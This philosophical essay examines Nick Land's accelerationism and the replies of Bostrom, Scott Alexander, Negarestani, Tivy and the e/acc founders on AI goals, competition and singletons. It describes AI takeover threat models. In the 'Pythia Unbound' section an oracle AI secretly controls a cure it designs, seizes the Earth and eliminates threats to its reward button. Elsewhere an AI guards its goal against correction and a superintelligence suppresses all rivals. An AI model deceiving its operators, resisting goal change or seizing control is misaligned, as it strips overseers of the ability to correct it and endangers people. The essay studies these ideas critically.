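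In a post called "Stupid Monsters", Land offers human beings as evidence for his view. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, and people invented contraception. He concludes that "any possible advanced intelligence has to be a volitionally self-reflexive entity", meaning that it must examine and revise what it wants. Many AI risk writers cite the same history as a reason for fear, since it suggests that a machine will not keep the goals its makers gave it. The history shows that goals can drift, but not that they drift towards intelligence, since people who stopped maximising their descendants took up things as different as chess, monastic life, television and sugar.

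Land's conclusion about which minds last does not refute Bostrom's thesis about which minds are possible. Every combination of intelligence and goal on Bostrom's graph could exist, and competition could still eliminate most of them. Land denies that an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, would survive for long among rivals.

That makes step 4 the important one, and the Omohundro drives themselves raise a difficulty for it. Selection can only act on goals if different goals lead to different rates of growth. Suppose one AI wants intelligence for its own sake and another wants paperclips. If the second is clever, it will first gather resources, improve its mind and deal with its rivals, and make paperclips only when it is safe to do so. Until then the two machines behave alike and grow alike, so neither gains share at the other's expense.

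Land's list of drives also leaves out goal-content integrity, which Bostrom treats as more basic than survival. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone, itself included, from changing the goal. If advanced minds pursue the Omohundro drives as reliably as Land believes, they will also work hard to keep the goals that he expects them to lose.

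### What it costs to keep a goal

By 2026 Land's defenders had a more careful version of the argument that tries to deal with this. They concede that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence is possible and that greater intelligence would not make a machine kind. But they argue that no one should expect such a machine by default, because keeping a rigid goal takes computation.

An AI built to make paperclips can use the ordinary concept of a paperclip while its picture of the world is rough and human, but as its physics improves it will stop thinking in terms of bits of bent wire. Each time its picture of the world changes, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip and check that it and its copies still agree. A rival whose only goal is more capability has less of this work to do, and Land's defenders argue that it will therefore win a long race.

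How much this matters depends on how the computing power needed to maintain a rigid goal grows. Suppose two AIs each start with 100 units of computing power, and the one without a rigid goal grows at 10% a year, compounding continuously. If maintaining its goal lowers the other's growth rate to 9%, that AI's share of the total falls to 27% after a century and to less than 1% after five centuries. If maintenance instead takes a fixed amount, say one unit a year, its share falls slightly and settles at about 47%.

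The argument works only if the effort of preserving a goal grows at least as fast as the mind, and nobody has shown that it does. A growing AI has more copies to supervise and probably goes through more changes in how it understands the world. But it doesn't need to know exactly what a paperclip is while it is building power stations. It could store the definition and wait until the end to translate it into its new terms.

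Bostrom foresaw a version of this. He lists a few cases in which an agent would have reason to change its final goals. In one, storing or processing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, so the agent would simplify the goal. He also notes that an agent might restate its goal in new terms to preserve it when its picture of the world changes.

If maintaining a goal really does take a lot of resources, complicated goals are most at risk. "Calculate the decimals of pi" is short and means the same thing in any physics. "Look after human beings in the way they would want on reflection" is long, vague and reliant on human concepts. This selection would therefore be harder on an AI with humane values than on the kind of AI the argument is meant to make implausible, a dangerous one with a simple goal. Land would not mind, and his defenders openly say that their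 view does not imply any love of human beings. For anyone who does care about them, this is a reason to want less competition among AI systems.

### One early winner

A machine with a foolish goal may not need to survive long competition, because it might gain a large enough lead to stop everyone else from competing. Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton, meaning that it has no significant opposition and can decide global policy alone. Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", which answers Land from the AI risk side, relies on the same possibility.

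Land's defenders regard this as the strongest objection they face. They reply that staying dominant is a very hard problem. A singleton has to watch for new threats, repair itself, control its copies and prepare for dangers it can't yet describe, so it can never stop improving its mind. They add that real neural networks are messy and have no goal safely sealed off from the rest of the system. They also find it strange that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world yet never notice that its goal of making paperclips was an accident of training.

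The first point shows that a singleton would have to be intelligent and keep becoming more so, but it gives no reason why the singleton would stop wanting paperclips. Noticing that it got this goal by accident wouldn't be enough either. Most parents know that their love for their children is a product of evolution, and they go on loving them. The remark about messy networks is better, because a singleton made of many copies is itself a population. If the copies differ, some may spread at the expense of others, which would endanger the singleton's goal from inside. But a digital mind can copy itself exactly and compare its current goal with a stored original, which no animal can do with its instincts. No one knows how well this would work over millions of years.

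### When intelligence doesn't pay

The sea squirt, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, spends its early life swimming in search of a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, because it has little further use for it and brains take a lot of energy to maintain.

This leads to a more damaging objection to Land than the possibility of a singleton. Thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any thinking that doesn't help a system spread enough to make up for the energy used. Self-copying spacecraft might be just clever enough to reach a new star, use its energy and build more of themselves. A fleet that also used energy to understand the universe would spread more slowly. If the first fleet wins, competition ends with spacecraft that spread like locusts and think only as much as spreading requires.

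Land's supporters reply that intelligence brings in energy as well as using it. Humans are the most intelligent species on Earth and control far more energy than any other. They add that the better strategist might win a conflict between fleets with fewer ships, and that successful groups would probably combine many levels of intelligence, as an army does.

These are fair points, but they support a weaker conclusion than Land's. Intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, and may do so again. But life on Earth took billions of years to produce one species that built a technological civilisation, and bacteria thrive without one. A mixture of clever and simple machines is also not the same as intelligence seeking intelligence. Selection favours intelligence only while it helps its owner to survive or spread, so an AI that kept acquiring intelligence for its own sake after it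 stopped being useful would lose ground to one that acquired only as much as it needed.

Anyone who thinks that whatever wins is good must also think the locusts would be good if they won. Some of Land's defenders avoid this conclusion by arguing that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are dead, whereas growing intelligence could keep creating new things of value. But they are then judging the outcome by whether it contains life and novelty rather than by what won, and they would have to apply the same test if the locusts won.

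### Between orthogonal and diagonal

Land describes his position as a diagonal, on which goals move towards intelligence itself as intelligence rises. The obliqueness thesis is a middle view, on which goals and intelligence are only partly linked.

Its main argument is that more intelligent agents should have more consistent preferences, and to that extent what an agent wants depends on how intelligent it is. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. Someone can offer it three swaps that return it to the drink it started with, three pence poorer. To avoid every such trap, an agent has to keep a huge number of preferences consistent with one another, which takes a lot of computation. A related argument is that an agent can only have preferences about things it can represent, so a rabbit can't have preferences about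 how to arrange computers around a star.

Consistency doesn't choose between goals, however. An agent may consistently prefer paperclips, or pi, or happy children, so Land's diagonal is wrong as well.

This seems right, but it weakens Bostrom's position less than its supporters suppose. He wrote "more or less," which already allows for simple minds that can't hold complicated goals. People who worry about AI care mostly about highly intelligent systems, and the obliqueness thesis still allows those systems a wide range of goals.

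On the middle view, a superintelligence devoted to human welfare and one devoted to paperclips would do much the same things for perhaps a million years. Both would gather energy, build computers and send probes to other stars, and their different purposes would matter only once the building was done. That may be true in empty space, but on Earth they would differ at once because, as Bostrom points out, human beings are made of usable matter and might get in the way. A few holders of the middle view answer that even a friendly machine might dismantle people and run them as simulations. Many people would not call that friendly, and the argument would then be about what "human welfare" means.

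Critics have also asked whether thinking changes values as much as both Land and the middle view assume. A person can learn a lot of mathematics without wanting anything different, and some people study moral philosophy for years and decide to keep the values they had. Land's supporters point to changes over longer periods, such as the fact that an early hominid could not have understood representative democracy, let alone wanted it. But brains, societies and circumstances all changed together over that time, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from thinking.

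### Pythia and the pill

"Pythia Unbound" takes its name from the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. In it, Land takes the machine's side in a story that AI risk researchers tell as a warning. Engineers build an AI that can only answer questions, and reward it by pressing a button. When someone asks it for a cure, it supplies the design for something that it secretly controls. It uses this to take over the Earth and then removes every threat to the button, beginning with people and ending with the eventual expansion of the Sun.

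Land's enthusiasm for this machine is odd. It is brilliant and has no rivals left, yet its only goal has always been to have its button pressed. The researchers invented it to illustrate orthogonality, but by Land's own argument it should have outgrown that goal long before it reached the Sun.

In "Will-to-Think", Land gives human beings a reason to take Pythia's side. He adapts another thought experiment from the AI risk literature, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want anyone to die. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land argues that refusing this pill means trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to doing right. He thinks this is self-defeating, since even deciding whether to think requires thinking.

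Gandhi has more options than that. He could look for a safer pill, take a quarter of one, or first try to work out which changes to his values he would regard as improvements and which as damage. All of these are ways of thinking harder. Land's remark about deciding to think shows that nobody can reason their way to a total rejection of reason, but Gandhi is only being careful about a single pill.

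Land's practical argument is stronger. If some people take the pill and others don't, he asks, "Who's going to win?" Those who refuse may well fall behind. He then generalises: "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." Any ambitious human project would go better with more intelligence, so Land concludes that people wanted greater intelligence all along.

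### Does winning make it good?

The philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks this inference in his talk *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025). He argues that needing oxygen to write doesn't mean that oxygen is what he really wants. Land uses "want" for a goal, then for something the goal requires, and then for the goal again. Negarestani adds that if everyone must pass through Pythia, the sane response is to demand the right to challenge her or to find a way around her.

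Vincent Lê, a philosopher sympathetic to Land, defends a very similar inference in Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*. He starts from Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. He argues that an agent can reach its goals only by using certain means, such as a better mind, creativity and resources, so anyone who wants anything must also want these. Lê concludes that acquiring means is the true end of intelligence. He thinks Bostrom and Negarestani both miss this because they accept the is-ought distinction, the principle that facts alone do not settle what ought to be.

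Lê has found something that the two really do share. He argues that some wants are built into wanting as such, which is more interesting than a simple confusion of "is" with "ought". But these wants are then conditional on having other wants. Everyone who wants to buy anything needs money, but a person who saves all her life without ever wanting to buy anything has missed the point of saving. How much someone needs also depends on the goal, and someone who wants a quiet life with a garden needs only a little power. Bostrom makes the same allowance for machines, since an agent that can rely on good advice, or that needs a lot of resources to gain knowledge, may prefer to know less.

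Negarestani was answering Lê's earlier essay "Spirit in the Crypt" (2019), not this one. By Negarestani's account, Lê wants to settle disputes about intelligence there by demonstration instead of discussion, and says that "only time will tell". Negarestani replies that time will show which side won. Whether that side deserved to win is a separate question, and the claim that time will answer it too itself needs reasons.

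He also separates being selected from being selected *for*. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection kept them because they pump, and the noise came along as a side effect. So even if the winners of some competition turn out to be intelligent, someone would still have to show that they won because of their intelligence. This is a good reply to Land's habit of inferring a process's purpose from its results. It is weaker against Land's step 4, which does give a mechanism, since a better mind is better at improving itself.

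Negarestani's most useful point, which he takes from the Russian thinker Alexander Bogdanov, is that people can remake the environment in which selection happens. If dumping waste in the river is free, a factory that pays to clean its waste will lose to one that dumps it. If the fine for dumping is higher than the cost of cleaning, the clean factory wins. Selection operates in both cases, but the law changes the result. "Let selection decide" is therefore incomplete advice unless it specifies the rules. Choosing the rules means deciding which results are worth having, a decision that Land's appeal to selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

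This applies to "Hell-Baked" too. If human courage exists because cowardly groups died out, people who value courage have a reason to be interested in its history, and perhaps to worry about losing it, but not to value the deaths. A surgeon may have learned her trade in a war and still not want another war. If wars were the only way to train surgeons, she would face a difficult choice, but the difficulty would come from how much she values surgery and human lives, and the wars would count only as a means.

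Pollack reaches a similar answer from Land's own premises. If nature has no purposes beyond the ones evolution happened to produce, nothing obliges anyone to make maximising intelligence their goal. Pollack could instead choose the health and happiness of human societies, or loving his neighbour. Land dismisses such attachments as "monkey business", but Pollack says he sides with them.

Land could reply that the monkeys will lose. They may, and that prospect would be a good reason to prepare. In the summer of 1940 many sensible people expected Germany to win the war, but that expectation gave them no reason to hope it would.

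The objections leave Land with a prediction about power. Negarestani wants institutions in which people can challenge the claims of any powerful system, correct its mistakes and reverse its decisions. But reviews and appeals take time, and he doesn't say how a society that holds them would keep up with a neighbour that doesn't.

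## Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch": an answer to Land from the AI risk side

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander centred his answer to Land on the threat from less scrupulous rivals. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) agrees with Land that unrestrained competition among firms, states and machines will probably destroy most of what people care about, but he wants to stop that competition, whereas Land sides with whatever wins it.

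In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. Alexander takes the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for competition that makes everyone worse off, though no competitor wants that. His most extreme case is an imaginary country where all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. Everybody hates the rules but follows them, because the first person to break them would be killed.

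### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's favourite example comes from his earlier essay against libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

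Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. Steve gains $299, and the other farmers lose $999 between them.

If k farms pollute, a polluter earns 1,000 − k dollars a month and a farm with a filter earns 700 − k.

| Farms polluting | Each polluter earns | Each farm with a filter earns | Whole lake earns |
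|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer gains $299 a month by switching off the filter, whatever the others do. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone ran a filter, but no farmer gains by switching back on alone. A voluntary pact helps less than it seems to, because a farmer earns the most by staying outside a pact that everyone else has signed.

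Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, in sweatshops whose owners would go bankrupt if they paid more, and in regions that cut taxes to attract business. Competitors who all want more of one thing get a chance to gain it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed.

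"Copy them or disappear" covers two different processes, imitation and selection. The fish farmers can see what Steve earns and do the same, so the lake can die without any farm closing. On Alexander's island of rats, the first rats have plenty of food and compose works of art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food leaves more descendants, and after some generations no rat composes anything. An appeal to conscience might work on the farmers, but it would not help the rats, because the ones it persuaded would die out.

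The farmers also have more ways out than the essay suggests. A fine of more than $299 a month would work here, as a fine did for the factory on the river. Many economists would say the underlying problem is that nobody owns the lake, since a single owner would choose $700,000 a month over nothing. And because the farmers meet every month, they could all agree to run their filters only as long as everyone else does. If Steve then turned his off, he would earn $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, provided the others noticed and were angry enough to give up their own income too.

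Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that assuming 95% selfishness instead would go a long way toward solving the problem. Whether that works in the lake example depends on how the other 5% is spread among the farmers. If every farmer counted a dollar lost by a neighbour as five cents of his own, Steve would weigh a gain of $299 against about $50 and still switch off his filter. To keep it on, he would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents. But if 50 of the thousand farmers cared enough to report polluters or refuse to trade with them, pollution might stop being profitable.

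### Four brakes on the race

If competition destroys every value that stands in its way, there should be no art, weekends or philosophy left by now. Alexander gives four reasons why there still are:

- Spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat well until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks that humanity is living on such a whale, because its wealth has grown faster than its numbers.
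- Physical limits. Even the cruellest slave owner had to let people eat and sleep, because exhausted people produce less.
- Customers, workers and voters. A coffee plantation has to grow coffee that people want to drink and offer jobs that people will take, so competition between plantations partly serves human wishes.
- Coordination. Laws, guilds, friendships and religions all combine an agreement with some way of punishing those who break it.

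He expects technology to wear down the first three. Once a machine can pick coffee more cheaply than a person, the plantation no longer has to please its workers. People without an income can't buy its coffee, so in time it won't have to please them as customers either. Minds that run as software could copy themselves until they had used up any surplus.

Alexander's example of runaway copying is the Quiverfull movement, a group of Christians who try to have as many children as possible. According to their literature, if 2% of a population has eight children per couple and everyone else has two, the 2% will be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, but according to the same literature, 80% of very religious children leave the church. If that applied to Quiverfull families, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink by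 a fifth each generation. In Lewontin's terms, the inheritance condition almost fails. A digital mind could pass on its convictions exactly, which would remove this limit on growth.

That leaves coordination, which technology can help as well as harm. Alexander thinks it works only when the people coordinating hold more than half the force, and a superintelligent machine would hold that much by itself.

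He therefore expects one of two endings. One is the outcome the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears, a single superintelligence with some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. The other is the economist Robin Hanson's world of emulated human minds that copy and edit themselves to compete for work. Alexander thinks these minds would eventually edit out love and art, though Hanson doesn't regard his scenario as a nightmare. Selection drives only Hanson's ending, because Yudkowsky's machine wins early and has no competitors after that.

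### Gnon

Gnon is Land's name for nature as a lawgiver. It reverses the initials of "Nature or Nature's God", a phrase adapted from the American Declaration of Independence. In his post "The Cult of Gnon" (2013), Land writes that "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed" (quoted by the blogger niplav in *rationalist gods*). An atheist and a Christian can both use the word, since both accept that some actions have bad consequences whatever anyone thinks of them.

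In Alexander's account, Land thinks that modern societies defy Gnon, and decline as a result, when they feed people who could not survive on their own, support the poor in ways that lead people he considers the wrong ones to have children, or let their culture decay. Land compares Gnon to the gods in a Rudyard Kipling poem who stand for old proverbs such as "If you don't work you die."

Alexander concedes much of this. He thinks societies that ignore natural constraints become poor and unstable and may fall. He also grants the conservative argument that long-lasting institutions have passed a test, so a random change to one is more likely to do harm than good. And he accepts that for now people must please Gnon enough to avoid starvation and invasion.

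Alexander goes no further than that. He argues that obeying nature does not guarantee survival, though Land writes as if it does. People who work also die, and a society that obeys every proverb can still lose to a better-armed one. Some wasps paralyse a caterpillar and lay eggs in it, and the young eat it alive. The process that produced those wasps also produced human kindness, and it does not favour keeping one over the other. Alexander answers Land's view that selection is the source of everything valuable by arguing that it produced valuable things by accident and may later destroy them.

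Alexander says that Land got 99.9% of the way and then missed the last turn, the orthogonality thesis. This is a little unfair, since Land knew the thesis and had written several posts about why he rejected it. But the thesis is what divides them. Land expects ever-growing intelligence to win, while Alexander expects the winner to care only about winning, or about a goal as pointless as paperclips, and doubts that it would have to be conscious.

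### Why a wall isn't enough

In "Capturing Gnon", the neoreactionary blogger Warg Franklin proposed a strong, traditional society that would keep capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under human control within its borders. Alexander admired this compromise, but he thinks such a society, which he calls a walled garden, would fail because everyone outside would go on competing, and the garden would have to join them, lose to them, or spend more and more on its wall.

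The wall can become expensive. Suppose the garden's economy and the rest of the world's start at the same size, but the garden's grows at 1% a year and the rest of the world's at 3%. The rest of the world spends 2% of its output on arms, and the garden is safe as long as it spends at least half as much. At first this takes 1% of the garden's output. After a century it takes about 7%, after two centuries about half, and some thirty-five years later all of it.

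This result depends on the cost of safety rising with the size of the rival. If a small nuclear arsenal deterred any attacker, however rich, the garden would need to spend only a roughly fixed sum, which would become easier to afford as it grew. Alexander's pessimism is more justified for threats that no arsenal can deter, such as an engineered disease or someone else's runaway AI.

So Alexander concludes that a garden is safe only if nothing is left outside it. In his words, "Only another god can kill Moloch." He hopes that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could get far enough ahead to suppress all competition permanently. If it had human values, it could let art, love and science continue even where they give no competitive advantage. One neoreactionary critic called this ambition hubris. Alexander answered that the hubris lies in expecting natural processes to spare anyone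 who submits to them.

Alexander moves quickly from the failure of one walled garden to the need for a god. States have sometimes solved problems like the fish farms' with a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside. Every country eventually joined, without a world government. But substitutes turned out to be affordable, and no army depended on the banned chemicals. Giving up more capable AI might mean giving up military power and a large part of future growth, so a treaty on AI would need much stronger penalties.

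### Bostrom's economy with nobody in it

The core of Alexander's argument goes back to Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", which describes two ways evolution might produce more and more complex systems while eliminating everything that makes life worth living. Many people assume instead that evolution tends towards richer and more admirable forms of life.

In one scenario, people have become software and can buy mental skills as needed. A mind that hires specialised modules for arithmetic, language or planning has no reason to keep its own. Minds that outsource more do better, until the economy consists of modules trading with one another, none of them conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive labour, because those who stop to enjoy themselves earn less and make fewer copies of themselves.

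Humour, music and dancing may have evolved partly as displays of a healthy brain, and Bostrom considers the hope that this usefulness would preserve them. But he suspects that advanced minds would have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as an inspection by someone both sides trust.

The case about unconscious modules depends on what consciousness requires, which economics cannot answer. If any system that plans and talks as well as a person must be conscious, selection cannot remove consciousness and keep the skills. If consciousness depends on details of how human brains are built, a cheaper design might do the same work without it. No accepted theory of consciousness settles which is true. The second case doesn't depend on such a theory, because we already know that people can be miserable and productive.

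Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, which can set rules for everybody. It could let competition continue but tax minds that care only about multiplying and subsidise those that lead lives worth living, so that the good lives spread. In the example of firms growing at 1% and 3%, this would be a two-point tax applied everywhere at once, so there would be no untaxed neighbour to take over.

Alexander makes the singleton a superintelligent machine, but Bostrom's concept is wider. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) counts a democratic world government as one, and even a set of self-enforcing global rules. He says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be insoluble in a world with many independent powers. A treaty that really bound everyone would then qualify, and the farmers' pact would be a small version of one.

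### Can the gardener stand outside the garden?

Alexander introduces the idea of a ruler above competition in a passage about kings. He says a monarch "has permanently won all competitions" and is therefore free of the pressures that push elected politicians into bad policy. He immediately adds that such a ruler may turn out to be Caligula.

Real monarchs never win power for good. They depend on generals, tax collectors and police chiefs, any of whom may back a rival, and they spend much of their time and money keeping these people loyal. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith make this case in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), which argues that the main difference between a dictator and an elected leader is how many supporters each has to satisfy. A dictator who starves the countryside to pay the army is responding to incentives, just as Steve was.

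A machine might not need generals, but it would still need to keep its own copies loyal, and Land's defenders doubt that it could do so forever. Before it could rule anything, it would also have to emerge from the race that Alexander describes. If laboratories that skimp on safety build their machines sooner, the race tends to select a careless gardener. Alexander recognizes that a machine with the wrong values is one of the two bad endings, but he offers no method for giving it the right ones. He ends by saying that some of the best minds of his generation are working on the problem.

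Land's case against a gardener can be put together from his other posts and interviews. In "Monkey Business" he argues that the modern age turns means into ends, so that in practice economic growth has become the purpose and people serve it. Pollack explains the older view that Land is attacking with the example of food, which people eat to stay alive and not for the sake of eating. On that view, an economy would likewise exist to serve the people in it. A gardener would be the most powerful tool anyone ever built, so by Land's argument it would be the one most likely to escape its purpose. Alexander's fear of Yudkowsky's ending is much the same.

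Land also thinks that a successful gardener would be a disaster. Wolf Tivy's 2023 Palladium essay *Make Yourself Human Again* describes Land as believing that intelligence decays once struggle stops. In "Will-to-Think", Land asks whether deliberately holding back one's own thinking could ever beat expanding it without limit. But Alexander's gardener would hold back its rivals rather than its own thinking, and without rivals it could be as intelligent as it likes.

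Land wants many small powers in place of a gardener. In June 2017, synthetic zerØ posted an interview with him titled "The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation". People who dislike one small state could leave for another, much as customers leave a bad shop, and no single mistake would bind everyone. The founders of e/acc later objected to central control on similar grounds. But by speaking of imposing fragmentation, Land concedes something to Alexander. Competitors merge and conquer one another, so a fragmented world stays fragmented only if something stops the largest from taking over the rest. Whoever did that would need the power to overrule every state on at least one point, and would therefore be a gardener with a single rule.

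Whether central control is worse than what it prevents depends partly on how much would survive without it. Say that a future people would fully endorse counts as 1, an empty one counts as 0, and a controller would produce one or the other. If competition is certain to end at 0, any chance of a good controller is worth taking. If competition would preserve 0.3, the controller's chance of being good must be above 30%. If a bad controller would instead produce something as bad as the good future is good, such as a permanent tyranny, that outcome counts as −1 and the chance must be above 65% to beat the same 0.3. Alexander's case for a god therefore relies heavily on his belief that competition would leave almost nothing. He admits the general difficulty when he describes politics as a trade-off between poor coordination and the risk of a Stalin.

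Land sometimes declines to take part in this kind of weighing. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê says that people often ask whether Land is for the process he writes about, and that from the standpoint of critical philosophy the question misses the point. Land answers, "Totally." That position is reasonable for someone who only predicts, but it fits badly with an essay which concludes that people really want Pythia, or with a wish to impose fragmentation.

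According to *Book Summaries*, an online set of notes, in his 2015 lectures Land treated talk about AI risk as a displaced conversation about capitalism. That may be true of some AI risk writers, but Alexander makes the connection openly. He discusses sweatshops and coffee plantations long before superintelligence, and treats all of them as the same problem.

### Tivy's third position

Tivy once told Land that people must make sure the whole system keeps serving human purposes, and Land politely called him a "monkey socialist". In the Palladium essay, Tivy says that Land was mostly right. He argues that people have spent centuries looking for ways to avoid trusting one another's judgement, such as double-entry bookkeeping, bureaucracy and the rule of law. A startup founder who claimed to be on the human side told Tivy that he had put algorithms in key positions because politicians and judges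 are corruptible. Tivy sees machines replacing human decisions as the end point of this habit, so in his view there is no strong human party waiting to build Alexander's garden.

Tivy disagrees with Land about what to do, and argues from Land's own premise. If competition among small, self-interested units is what produces intelligence, then a person who gives up family and ambition to serve the progress of intelligence in general is behaving like one of Alexander's artistic rats, and will lose to people who pursue their own plans. Tivy thinks the same is true of people who devote their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe. He adds that anyone who believes the outcome is inevitable may as well attend to something else.

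His advice is to stop worrying about the destiny of the species and become as capable and independent as possible. He once asked himself how he would design a computer for a dangerous superintelligence, and realised that he wanted to use that computer himself. It would have shown more information, offered more choices and protected him from less.

This has some merit as advice to a discouraged young engineer, but it doesn't solve the problem of the lake, where Steve is already capable, independent and pursuing his own plans. Tivy sees that such people may together cause human extinction, and he calls this part of the game.

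He takes comfort in the idea that the future will always contain agents, even if they are not human. But Bostrom's outsourced modules would bid, plan and outmanoeuvre one another as well as any agent, and nobody would be there to enjoy or regret the result. If that future would be a loss, something besides agency must also be worth saving.

Tivy's concern for agency raises a difficulty for Alexander, whose gardener would make the most important decisions for everyone. Alexander could answer that a gardener with human values would leave people plenty to decide, because people value deciding things for themselves. But some of the decisions people most want to make are about how to outdo one another, and the gardener's job is to overrule them when they go too far.

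## The founding notes of effective accelerationism, 2022

The founders of effective accelerationism wanted a movement that would speed up competition, rather than Alexander's gardener or Tivy's private self-reliance. They believed that the laws of physics favored such a movement.

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 and described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has many members who worry about AI. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they said they had put together quickly.

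In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Few people had known this before (Fortune, 2023). Verdon explained the movement's ideas at length in an interview that month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Bayeslord was still anonymous at the time.

Verdon had a financial interest in persuading governments to leave AI alone. He told Fridman that he wrote the e/acc manifesto at around the time he founded Extropic, a start-up that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes as developing a new kind of chip for running AI models, with about $14 million in seed funding. Verdon says he used a pseudonym so that people would judge his ideas without regard to his job or status, but it also kept readers of the notes from knowing about his financial interest for seventeen months. The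 technology critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses. She may be right about many of the people who adopted the label, but Verdon's own arguments are specific enough to check without trusting him.

### From free energy to free markets

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and end with a recommendation. They use two of its terms, free energy and entropy. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the energy in food or petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out, and burning petrol increases it.

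| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Life began when matter rearranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings and so preserve and copy itself. | Physics |
| Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely. | Physics |
| Evolution is a special case, since living things that replicate use up free energy faster. | Biology, derived from physics |
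| Intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation. It finds patterns that help a living thing to get resources. | Biology |
| States, firms and other groups are larger organisms, which compete for resources. | Biology, by analogy |
| Under capitalism, resources usually go to the groups that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence. | Economics |
| People should help this process to speed up. | Value |

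The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on driven matter. How much of it he has established needs its own discussion, but the later claims could be wrong even if the physics is right.

Evolution doesn't always favour living things that use more energy. It favours whatever leaves more copies, and when food is short, that may be the organism that eats least. The sea squirt, for example, reduces its energy consumption by digesting part of its own brain.

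Comparing firms with organisms makes growth look like health. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, Beff Jezos called giving to charity a waste because a charity is "not a self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". But a charitable effort can stop growing because it has succeeded, as the campaign that eradicated smallpox did. Many things people pay for, such as fire brigades and funerals, are also worth having whether or not they grow.

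The economic claim, that resources flow towards usefulness to civilisation, matters most for policy but is only partly true. Customers and investors give money to firms that are useful to them. That often helps everyone else too, which is why market economies have done so much better than planned ones. But Steve got ahead of the other fish farmers by polluting the lake they shared. Resources flow that way only where prices or laws make people pay for the harm they do.

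Verdon and Bayeslord get from physics to economics partly by changing what "utility" means. At first it is something that matter extracts from its surroundings to keep itself going. Later it is a firm's usefulness to civilisation, and by the end it is what civilisation ought to produce on "grander and grander scales". They also drop entropy from the argument. Their physics describes matter turning free energy into entropy, as a forest fire does very effectively, but they recommend that civilisation turn free energy into utility. Thermodynamics gives no reason to think the second process is more likely because the first is.

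Verdon and Bayeslord recommend following the "will of the universe", which they explain as "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". The quotation marks around the first phrase are theirs, so they presumably don't think the universe wants anything. But a bias in nature isn't a reason to approve of where it leads, just as winning didn't make Land's machines good. Verdon came closer to stating the missing premise when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the process which produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going".

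More recent writers also move from a claim about physics to a claim about what people should do. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) is about the strain that computing puts on the biosphere, yet it includes an argument that nobody should halt computing's growth, because the scaling of systems is one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe".

Verdon proposes measuring what is good by how much energy a civilisation uses. He complains that effective altruists count happiness, which people can get by scrolling through videos all day, and he prefers energy use because he thinks it is physical and hard to fake. But it is quite easy to fake, since a country that replaced its 9-watt LEDs with 60-watt filament bulbs would appear to have advanced while getting about the same amount of light. Verdon could reply that wasteful countries fall behind in the long run, but then energy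 use would be a rough sign of success, which would have to be defined some other way.

### What they take from Land

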